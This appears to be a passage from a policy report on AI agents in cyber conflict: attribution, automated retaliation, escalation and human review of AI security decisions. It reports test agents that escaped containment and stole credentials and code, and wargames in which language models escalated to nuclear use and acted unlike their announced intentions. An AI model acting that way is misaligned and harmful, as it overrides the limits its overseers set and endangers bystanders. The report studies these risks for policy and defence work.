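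By September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all confirmed similar accidents, in which their models entered real organisations' systems during tests.

### What a counterattack would have hit

Most of the available targets for an automatic counterattack during the intrusion belonged to bystanders. Some of the compromised servers collected their instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, so software that attacked the source of the commands would have attacked Hugging Face, the company it was defending.

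The agents' main outside base was an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone. Modal said the intruder had not compromised its platform, so the customer would have suffered most from a strike there. The agents also stored stolen material in a user's account on another service. OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services, along with public websites for sharing text, capturing web requests and taking screenshots of pages.

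Disabling any one of these services would probably have delayed the attack, but the hundreds of agents might soon have found another route through the others.

A strike on OpenAI would have hit the company responsible, but it would have been pointless because the attack had ended a week before anyone could have identified the company. OpenAI also began shutting down the tests as soon as its staff understood what had happened. A hostile government would not have done the same, but a defender watching the attack could not have known whether it came from OpenAI or from such a government.

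Schneier, a security specialist, concludes that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. American investigators would have seen an AI system steal credentials and private code over a weekend, which fits espionage. The company might have denied everything in good faith because its staff did not yet know what had happened, but a guilty company would have issued the same denial. Nobody could have determined from the attack's logs whether China was legally responsible for a private firm's test.

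### When the attacker is an AI agent

Investigators have often identified people by their habits. The first two columns of the table draw on cases that Rid and Buchanan describe, and the third suggests how each clue changes when an AI agent does the work.

| Clue | What it revealed about people | What changes with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Servers that US prosecutors linked to Chinese officers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends in Shanghai | An agent can work at any hour |
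| Language | Spanish slang in Careto, a spying program, suggested native speakers | A model can write in many languages, whatever its operator speaks |
| Code | Stuxnet and Duqu, another piece of malware, shared rare components | An agent can write new code for each target |
| Personal slips | The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, had once posted an email address containing his real name | The operator types less and has fewer chances to slip |

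People could fake most of these clues before AI, as Rid and Buchanan point out for working hours and language. With AI agents, the clues may disappear even when nobody is trying to hide them.

Agents also leave traces of their own. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) describes a ransomware operation called JadePuffer, whose malicious code contained long comments explaining why the agent had chosen certain databases. People who write malware rarely explain their choices this way. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinctive signs of how they operated. Timing may be another sign, because an agent tends to act in bursts and pause while the model generates the next step.

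Clues like these can show that an AI agent carried out an attack, which helps with the operational question. They are much weaker evidence of who was running the agent. A thousand customers of the same AI company may produce code with the same style of comment. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reports that intruders now use ready-made agent software such as ARTEX, a type of tool originally meant for authorised security testing. If a criminal gang and an intelligence service both use it, their attacks may look alike. A human attacker could also paste in chatty comments to make an attack look like the work of a runaway AI model.

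The OpenAI agents may have been unusually easy to trace. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that they improvised with public internet services, which left records anyone could read, whereas attackers who build their own systems for agents leave fewer such records. But private systems can help investigators too. Renting a server usually leaves registration and payment records, and an attacker who reuses a server links the attacks made from it.

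In the autumn of 2026, public records allowed a team at the security company Asymmetric Security to investigate, in just 48 hours, reports that OpenAI's agents had targeted Australian government sites and other organisations. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found evidence that agents had used attackers' reconnaissance methods and reached test versions of websites. They concluded that the agents had probably been looking for health data and other statistics as part of an assigned task. An Australian analyst who saw only the probing could reasonably have suspected a foreign spy. The team started from reports that already named OpenAI, so the result doesn't show that outsiders could have identified the company without them. The team also could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data, because some records had been erased or were out of reach.

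AI companies have become a new source of evidence because they can see what their customers ask a model to do. Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign relied on its records of how the attackers had used Claude. Such records may link an attack to an account within hours, but they don't reveal who told the account holder to act, and outsiders often can't check them. If the attacker runs a downloaded model on private machines, no company has these records. Michael Dalton of OpenAI expects attackers to start using teams of agents on purpose, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. Careful attackers will have good reason to run those agents on models that no company monitors.

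### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

A government might accept some risk of hitting the wrong target if the threat of retaliation prevented enough attacks. Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky use game theory to examine this trade-off in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). In their model, any of several potential attackers may strike a defender, who receives an imperfect signal about whether an attack has happened and who made it. Because the defender wants to punish only the guilty party, it retaliates only when it is sufficiently sure.

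Better detection can backfire in this model. Suppose the defender retaliates only when it is at least 80 per cent sure who attacked. Each year it detects ten attacks that seem to come from country A, of which A made nine and country B made one. The defender is therefore 90 per cent sure each time that A is responsible, and retaliates.

New sensors then catch another six attacks a year that used to go unnoticed. All six passed through servers in A, but A and B made three each, and the defender cannot distinguish them from the original ten. The chance that A is guilty in any one case is now

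(9 + 3) / (10 + 6) = 75 per cent

This is below 80 per cent, so the defender stops retaliating, even for the nine attacks it used to punish. Country A can now attack more often without being punished. It could raise its detected attacks from 12 to 16 before the defender was 80 per cent sure again (16 out of 20).

The damage comes from mixing doubtful cases with clear ones. If the defender could tell which attacks only the new sensors had caught, it could keep retaliating for the original ten. In the model, deterrence grows stronger when the defender catches more attacks of every kind without making the culprit harder to identify, or when it has fewer false alarms.

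One country's aggression can also encourage another's. Suppose ten attacks a year seem to come from B, eight made by B and two by A. The defender can be 80 per cent sure that B made any one of them, which is just enough to punish B. If A doubles its attacks, B is guilty in only eight of 12 cases, or 67 per cent, so B escapes punishment, as A already did. B then has a reason to attack more.

A defender can even pursue too much certainty. Suppose A made eight of ten attacks, and the defender, 80 per cent sure that A made each one, retaliates against A every time. Better forensic work then separates the attacks into five that A certainly made and five that are doubtful, of which A made three. The defender now retaliates only for the first five. It no longer punishes A for two attacks that B made, but three of A's eight attacks go unpunished, when previously none did. Many governments would gladly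 accept that exchange, but it weakens the threat to A.

A defender can restore some of the threat of retaliation by committing to it in advance. In the example with the new sensors, a defender that is 75 per cent sure would rather not retaliate after an attack, and A knows this. If the defender could commit in advance to retaliating whenever it is 75 per cent sure, A would expect punishment for all 12 of its detected attacks and might give up most of them.

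However, four of the 16 strikes would punish A for B's attacks. If the threat worked perfectly and A stopped attacking, B's four attacks could still look like A's, and every remaining strike would punish A for an attack it had not made.

Baliga and his co-authors find that committing to retaliate more after every signal is not always a defender's best policy. A threat deters a country only if attacking makes punishment more likely. Suppose a signal pointing to country B appears 40 per cent of the time when B attacks and 30 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If the defender always retaliates after that signal, attacking raises B's risk of punishment by only ten percentage points, because B already faces a 30 per cent risk when it doesn't attack.

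A government can publicly commit to responding to certain attacks and still have people check the evidence before it does. Software that retaliates by itself would make that commitment harder to break, but it would also retaliate when someone had forged the evidence, as the makers of Olympic Destroyer did.

The model also assumes that attackers choose to attack and can weigh the consequences. OpenAI's managers made no such choice in July 2026, so a threat to retaliate against anyone who hacked Hugging Face would not have restrained them, though the prospect of a penalty for careless testing might have. Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law, and compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Prosecutors took more than a year to convict the worm's author through an ordinary investigation and trial.

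## Whether automatic responses could escalate a conflict

In August 2014, Wired published an interview with Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who had leaked the agency's documents a year earlier. Snowden described a US programme called MonsterMind. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the programme's software would watch for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign attack and could fire back without human involvement.

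Snowden objected that MonsterMind could strike back at the wrong target, because attackers often route their traffic through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". MonsterMind's existence is unproven. The account rests on Snowden's word, the interview described the programme as still in development, and the NSA declined to comment on the specifics.

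The objection holds whether or not the programme existed. An automatic response could escalate a conflict, making it more severe or wider in scope, even if nobody intends it. The response could hit the wrong country, a defensive action could have side effects across a border, or two automatic systems could each treat the other's response as an attack.

### Retaliating against the wrong country

Suppose an intruder in country A takes over a hospital's server in country B and uses it to attack a network in country C. C's software traces the traffic to the server and disables it, so the hospital's doctors lose their patient records. Investigators in B correctly trace the damage to C, and as far as B knows, the attack was unprovoked. If B retaliates, C sees a second attack from B, which seems to confirm that B made the first one.

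C's software made the only factual mistake, at the start, and both governments then acted reasonably on what they could see. To stop the exchange, C would have to admit that its software had hit a hospital, and B would have to believe that it was an accident. A state that wanted B and C to fight could start such an exchange with forged evidence like that found in Olympic Destroyer.

People can make the same mistake. US officials suspected Iraq in the Solar Sunrise case, but they had not retaliated when investigators found that teenagers were responsible. At Hugging Face, it took a week after the last attack to identify the culprit. Software that retaliates within seconds would act long before such evidence arrived.

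### A defence that cuts off a neighbour

Yazdinejad and colleagues describe an electricity-grid scenario in which software defends a substation by isolating parts of the data network and blocking outside sources. They argue that a neighbouring country could mistake these actions for an attack, even though the software never attacks anyone.

Here is one way this could happen between two invented countries, North and South, that share a grid and are in the middle of a border dispute:

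1. North's software isolates a substation near the border.
2. The electricity that flowed through the substation shifts to other lines. One of these, in South, overloads and disconnects, and a town loses power.
3. North's software has also blocked a range of outside addresses, so South's grid operator loses its data connection to North.
4. South's government sees a blackout and a loss of contact at the same moment, and asks North for an explanation.
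5. North's ministers know nothing about it, because the software belongs to a private company whose engineers are still reading the logs. They deny everything in good faith.

An action on one country's power grid can cut power in others. On 4 November 2006, a German grid operator switched off a high-voltage line so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. Other lines overloaded, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power, many of them in other countries. The outage led to an inquiry rather than a crisis because the countries were on good terms and the operator could explain what it had done.

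Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that international rules on cyber conflict assume deliberate acts by states. In their scenario, a private company's software acts without any official intending it to, so South has little guidance on whether to treat the blackout as an accident or hold North responsible. The software also changes conditions on the grid before diplomats can talk.

Automatic responses are less likely to escalate a conflict through physical effects, such as a blackout, under current practice, which typically leaves physical switching to a person. They could still affect a neighbour by blocking connections or rerouting traffic. Such disruption gives less cause for a crisis than a blackout would, but it is probably more common.

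### Two systems that respond to each other

Automatic systems on both sides could escalate a conflict even if each followed its instructions. Suppose side A's software finds an intrusion and probes the server it came from. Side B's software, which protects that server, classes the probe as an attack and disables the machine that sent it. A's software then responds by disabling two of B's machines.

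A simple model shows when such an exchange grows. Let *h* be the harm in the first attack, and suppose that each system responds with *r* times the harm it detects. After *n* responses, the harm in the latest one is

*h* × *r*ⁿ

If *r* is 1.5, the tenth response does about 58 times as much harm as the first attack, and it comes after 20 seconds if each response takes two seconds. If *r* is 0.8, the tenth response does only about a tenth as much harm. When the two systems differ, the product of their multipliers determines whether the exchange escalates. If A's multiplier is 1.5 and B's is 0.6, the product is 0.9 and the exchange dies down. One restrained system can therefore stop the spiral, and a system that never acts outside its own network has a multiplier of zero.

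The multipliers in real systems would vary, and a mistake can raise them. If B's software scores a harmless probe as a serious attack, it will launch a serious response, even if B's government set it to respond in proportion.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario with a similar spiral. States program their border drones to counter-attack whenever the other side crosses a line, each counter-attack crosses another line, and the exchange grows into a global war. The scenario does not include an estimate of how likely this is.

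### The comparison with a stock market crash

Writers on autonomous weapons call this danger a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, a fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on US shares, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other traders' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

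The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent on the day. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, buyers returned, and prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the crash to illustrate how automated retaliation systems might cause a similar incident "with missiles instead of stocks".

The comparison with trading programs exaggerates the danger in one respect, because those programs all had access to the same market and could affect one another instantly, whereas software that retaliates against a foreign network first needs a way in. Even in the UK test on the simulated Zero Energy network, the fastest AI attack took more than five hours. An automatic system could strike within seconds only where someone had already prepared access, so the exchange would probably stall once each side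 had used up its prepared targets. Traffic floods are an exception because they don't require a break-in.

In other respects, the comparison with a flash crash understates the danger of a flash war. An exchange could pause trading for everybody, and the markets later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No one has the authority to pause two states' software, and nobody can undo the harm from a blackout. Traders also all see the same price, while two governments can disagree about whether a disconnected power line was an attack.

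### Why cyber operations have seldom escalated

States have attacked one another's networks for decades without starting a war. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness catalogued 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 for their book *Cyber Strategy* (2018). Most were espionage or minor disruption, and the victims generally either did not retaliate in kind or did so with similar or lower severity. The catalogue covers only operations that became public, so it could miss secret exchanges, but a serious escalation would have been hard to hide.

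Public attitudes may make governments less likely to escalate after a cyber attack. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) asked Americans how their country should respond to a hypothetical attack by cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were far more reluctant to escalate after a cyber attack, even when its effects were the same as those of the other attacks. Their answers don't show how ministers would act in a crisis, but ministers do have to consider what voters will support.

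Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan (2023) argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. Getting into a valuable target takes time, so a state may have no suitable response ready. The effects are usually limited and hard to predict. Secrecy also lets both governments avoid a public confrontation. A cyber operation can even reduce tension by giving a government an alternative to force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a US drone, Donald Trump called off air strikes that he said might have killed 150 people. The United States reportedly carried out a cyber attack on Iranian military computers instead.

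Lohn likewise finds that responses have mostly been restrained, and that most retaliation has stayed within cyberspace, apart from some arrests and sanctions. AI could reinforce this pattern by making another cyber attack the easiest way to retaliate. But he warns that AI could also increase the number of attacks, and so the chance that one of them provokes a military response. If each attack had a one-in-1,000 chance of provoking a military response, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10 per cent with 100 attacks and 63 per cent with 1,000.

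The main limitation of this evidence is that people chose the responses. Some causes of restraint would still apply to software. An automatic system needs access to its target just as a human operator does, and its effects would be just as uncertain. Other causes depend on human judgement. Trump held back because he thought 150 deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A government can decide to ignore an attack because it wants a trade deal. Kreps and Schneider's respondents treated cyber attacks as less serious than equally damaging attacks by other means, but software that ranks attacks only by damage would not make that distinction. Designers could program restraint into the software, but they would have to anticipate the reasons for it. Lohn lists delegating decisions to less qualified AI agents as one way AI could cause accidental escalation.

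### Wargames about nuclear command

The stakes are highest if a cyber attack affects the systems that leaders use to control nuclear weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used a wargame with 580 players to test how people respond to this risk. Teams acted as a national cabinet in a crisis with another nuclear-armed state. The researchers varied whether a team could disable the enemy's nuclear command system by cyber attack, and whether its own system might be vulnerable.

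Teams that believed they could disable the enemy's command system were more inclined to attack its nuclear forces. This confidence was more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability, which didn't create an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. A real attack on the enemy's nuclear forces might fail, and the enemy might launch its weapons before losing them.

Vulnerability also encouraged teams to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it, so that an attack on their communications could not prevent them from retaliating. People who were cautious about using nuclear weapons themselves could thus set up a system that made accidental use more likely. The players knew they were in a game, and the study tested human decisions rather than automatic systems. The study is still relevant because leaders may give up control out of fear of a cyber attack.

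### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of a single model control eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks through cyber attacks to nuclear strikes. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They ran each combination of five models and three opening scenarios ten times.

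All five models showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. In the scenario that opened with a cyber attack, GPT-4 took no violent actions, while nuclear strikes made up 0.17 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear strikes 6.7 per cent of the time. Opening with a cyber attack did not clearly increase escalation, as average scores were higher than with a neutral opening for two of the four safety-trained models and lower for the other two.

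These models are now several generations old. Small changes in set-up can also change the results considerably. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) showed this with a similar game and one small model. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by 48 per cent. This is encouraging for a government that controls its own software, but a rival government cannot see the software's instructions. The game also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a model could have scored well by giving in.

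In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four training exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round, although this may partly reflect the options on offer. The models still mostly justified their choices in the language of cooperation and stability, so an official who judged a model by its explanations could easily miss the change.

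The most detailed study of this kind is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from that intention. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

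In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. That figure may overstate actual use, because it counts every option above the threshold, including a threat of strategic attack. Only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear moves that Payne could follow up led the opponent to de-escalate. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

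The results on time pressure are particularly relevant to automatic responses. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look much safer than it was, though Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

The other concerns accidents, in which the game replaced a player's choice with a more severe action and told only that player. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out war. The opponent could not see that GPT-5.2 had intended a less severe action, just as South's government could not see that North's software was only defending a substation.

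The rules partly explain how violent the games became. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some storylines included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A cautious player could therefore expect to lose, whereas the result of caution is seldom so clear in a real crisis. Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that he ran every game in English, and asks whether a prompt in another language might make a model more restrained.

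All of these games put models in the role of national leaders. A defensive agent that can isolate servers and block traffic has far fewer options, and most of them cannot hurt another country. The simulations are a strong reason not to let a current model decide on retaliation by itself, but they provide much less evidence about whether automatic containment would escalate a conflict.

### Restraints that states could adopt

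States can try to block each path to escalation separately. The table shows what five commonly proposed restraints would do.

| Restraint | Retaliation against the wrong country | Side effects across a border | Two systems responding to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action only on one's own networks | Prevents it, unless a person orders it | Little effect | Stops most of it |
| A delay before any action abroad | Allows time to find the mistake | No effect | Slows it to human speed |
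| Direct lines between governments | Help if officials talk before the strike | Help to explain the disruption | Too slow to stop the first exchanges |
| Notification of neighbours | Little effect | Reduces misunderstanding | Helps if the other system can use the notice |
| A ban on automatic retaliation | Prevents it, if states comply | No effect | Stops most of it, if states comply |

**Confining automatic action to one's own networks** is the simplest restraint because a state can adopt it alone. In the model above, it sets that state's multiplier to zero, even if the rival's software is aggressive. The state gives up little, since its software can still cut off an intruder. But the state needs to define "own network" carefully. For example, a ministry that rents space on a foreign cloud service might disrupt other customers by shutting down what it regards as its own server.

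**A delay before action abroad** gives people time to check the evidence and the other government time to explain. The right length depends on what officials need to find out. An hour is enough to telephone the owner of a hospital server, but it would not have been long enough to find out who attacked Hugging Face. A government could require 24 hours by default and let a named official shorten it in a war. Attackers may have abandoned the server by then, so the government has to accept that some strikes will miss them.

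In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a direct telephone line between the White House and the Kremlin for cyber crises, and to exchange messages through the centres they use for notices about nuclear weapons. The Obama administration used the message channel in 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Such channels only help if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A call also takes minutes at best, so it can't prevent the first exchange between machines, though it can keep people from escalating afterwards.

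Notification could keep pace with automatic responses if software sent the notices. North's system might notify South's operator that it had isolated a substation for defensive reasons and would review the step in ten minutes. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that neighbouring operators agree in advance on which automatic actions are acceptable, and that the arrangement be judged by how quickly notices arrive and whether both sides understand the terms the same way. The notices also need protection, because an attacker who could forge one might disguise a real attack as a defensive measure, and a genuine one shows a hostile neighbour where the grid is in trouble.

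A ban on automatic retaliation is the hardest to verify. An inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a person ordered a strike, and a state could technically comply by having an officer approve every recommendation within a second. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a deeper problem: two states could sign an agreement while each relied on its own AI model for advice, and no method exists to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A ban could still be worthwhile. Retaliation is seldom urgent, so states would lose little by obeying it, and military lawyers would have a reason to object when someone proposed a system that retaliates automatically.

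In a partial precedent, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification and did not mention cyber operations.

### What states had agreed by late 2026

In July 2025, United Nations members agreed to create a permanent forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism, to replace a series of temporary working groups starting in 2026. The forum decides by consensus. Its founding agreement did not limit automatic responses or ban automatic retaliation.

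The forum did inherit some useful tools, including a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts that governments can use to reach one another during an incident. More than 100 states had joined the directory by 2025. The forum also inherited 11 voluntary norms dating from 2015. Under one of them, states should consider all relevant information about an incident, including its wider context and the difficulty of attribution. Software that retaliates within seconds could hardly do that, so a government could argue that automatic retaliation already violates the norm. The norms provide much less guidance on the side effects of defensive measures. Yazdinejad and colleagues found in July 2026 that UN norms still did not address automatic measures by private operators that affect other countries.

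The United States and China have made a little more progress on communication. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

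Shortly before the next round of the dialogue, due in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods of testing AI and set up direct alerts for serious incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models. If a Chinese company's test had caused the Hugging Face intrusion, such a warning might have prevented a crisis, provided the company had realised in time what its models were doing.

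EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The September statements also left open whether an "AI incident" includes defensive software that disrupts the other country's networks, and did not commit either government to keeping a person in charge of retaliation.

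## Whether human reviewers still exercise judgement

Requiring a person's approval before retaliating or disconnecting a server helps only if that person can judge the request in the time allowed.

Suppose that an AI agent reads 4,000 log entries in two minutes and asks permission to disconnect a payroll server. The person on duty might respond in any of these ways (the times are rough guesses):

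| What the reviewer does | Time needed | Mistakes the reviewer could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the analysis by reading the logs and reaching a separate conclusion | Over two hours, at two seconds an entry | Flaws in the agent's reasoning |
| Checks for obvious errors by asking whether the request makes sense | Two minutes | The wrong server, or an update that the payroll team had planned |
| Confirms the request by clicking "approve" | Five seconds | Almost none |

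The Cipher Brief essay on tempo describes a dilemma for human reviewers. If they repeat the machine's work, they use up the time it saved, but if they do less, they cannot tell whether its reasoning was right. When a reviewer merely confirms the machine's output, the organisation still has to wait for an answer but gains almost no safety.

The dilemma is milder when an answer is easier to check than to find. An analyst might need hours to find the one login that reveals a break-in, but only a minute to verify it once the agent has pointed it out. However, the analyst then sees only the evidence the agent selected, and may miss a record elsewhere that provides an innocent explanation for the login.

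The essay accepts that a quick check for obvious errors is valuable, and that reviewers' corrections can help improve the software. If reviewers cannot check properly, it recommends slowing the system or narrowing its task until they can. An organisation that does neither should admit that the software is making the decision and design its controls accordingly.

### The digital escorts

In the essay's clearest example of empty approval, humans reviewed the work of other humans, not AI. ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department computer systems. The department allows only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle its most sensitive data, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. An engineer would briefly describe a job, such as updating a firewall,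 and the escort would paste the engineer's commands into the government's system with little inspection.

Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. One contractor's job advertisement, with pay starting at $18 an hour, required a security clearance but listed technical skills only as desirable. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". Microsoft replied that it trained the escorts and had a further internal review process. ProPublica did not identify any attack carried out this way.

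The escorts' main problem was probably a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of time. The contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of requests a month, or less than one per escort per working day. Slowing the engineers down would have achieved little, because the escorts didn't know enough to use the extra time. An analyst who approves commands that only an AI agent could have written is in a similar position.

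Erickson said the arrangement at least provided "a recording and a witness". These can help investigators afterwards but don't stop a harmful command. In September 2025, the Pentagon banned suppliers from using staff in China to work on its systems and, ProPublica reported, required them to keep digital records of maintenance by their foreign engineers.

### How automation weakens its supervisors

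Even skilled reviewers may lose their skills. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating industrial plants can make their operators both more important and less able to do their job. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens.

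Skills also fade without practice. An operator who has only watched for months may have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A security manager woken at night to approve a response has had no such preparation.

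Bainbridge also anticipated the dilemma that the Cipher Brief essay describes. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, its supervisor cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. Security centres could face the same problem if AI takes over the routine alerts from which junior analysts learn.

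Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as a recommendation to isolate a healthy server, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Better software can make this bias worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more of these errors with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but its reviewers become complacent and miss 80 per cent of its mistakes instead of 30 per cent. Uncaught mistakes still fall from 3 per cent of decisions to 0.8 per cent. But the reviewers now catch only one mistake in five, so they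 provide little protection if an attacker deceives the agent.

### Who takes a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, that was described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

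Knowledge of AI affected how often people switched their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the lowest score, peaked at 25 per cent for those with slightly higher scores, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI.

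Switching is sometimes reasonable, however. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice questions right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. The curve shows how much people relied on advice but not how often it misled them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, measured the mistakes directly. It gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. On the easier questions, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Both percentages are shares of a total that includes trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups,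 the estimated rates were 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

Both groups rejected correct AI advice much more often, in about 45 per cent of trials. This is dangerous too, because an analyst who wrongly rejects a recommendation to isolate a server leaves the intruder connected. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

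Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study cannot prove it because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were also better at identifying aircraft during practice. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which matter a great deal in cyber defence because a reviewer may never look at an attack the software missed.

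### Studies of security analysts

Before language models, researchers mostly worried that analysts would stop taking alarms seriously. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners for their 2022 paper *99% False Positives*. Many of the alarms the practitioners described were correct matches on legitimate activity, like the alerts that Yang and colleagues later counted.

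AI has shifted the worry towards missed attacks. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most welcomed language models for routine work such as writing reports but did not want them making the main security decisions. They feared that colleagues would rely on a model and overlook an attack it had dismissed. These are opinions rather than measurements, and the interviews began in January 2025, when models were much weaker.

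*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports one of the few controlled experiments. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts with an AI recommendation, which came with one of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert | Changed their decision after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
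| The AI's confidence, shown as a bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 12% |
| A short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 18% |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 19% |
| A confidence bar, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 23% |

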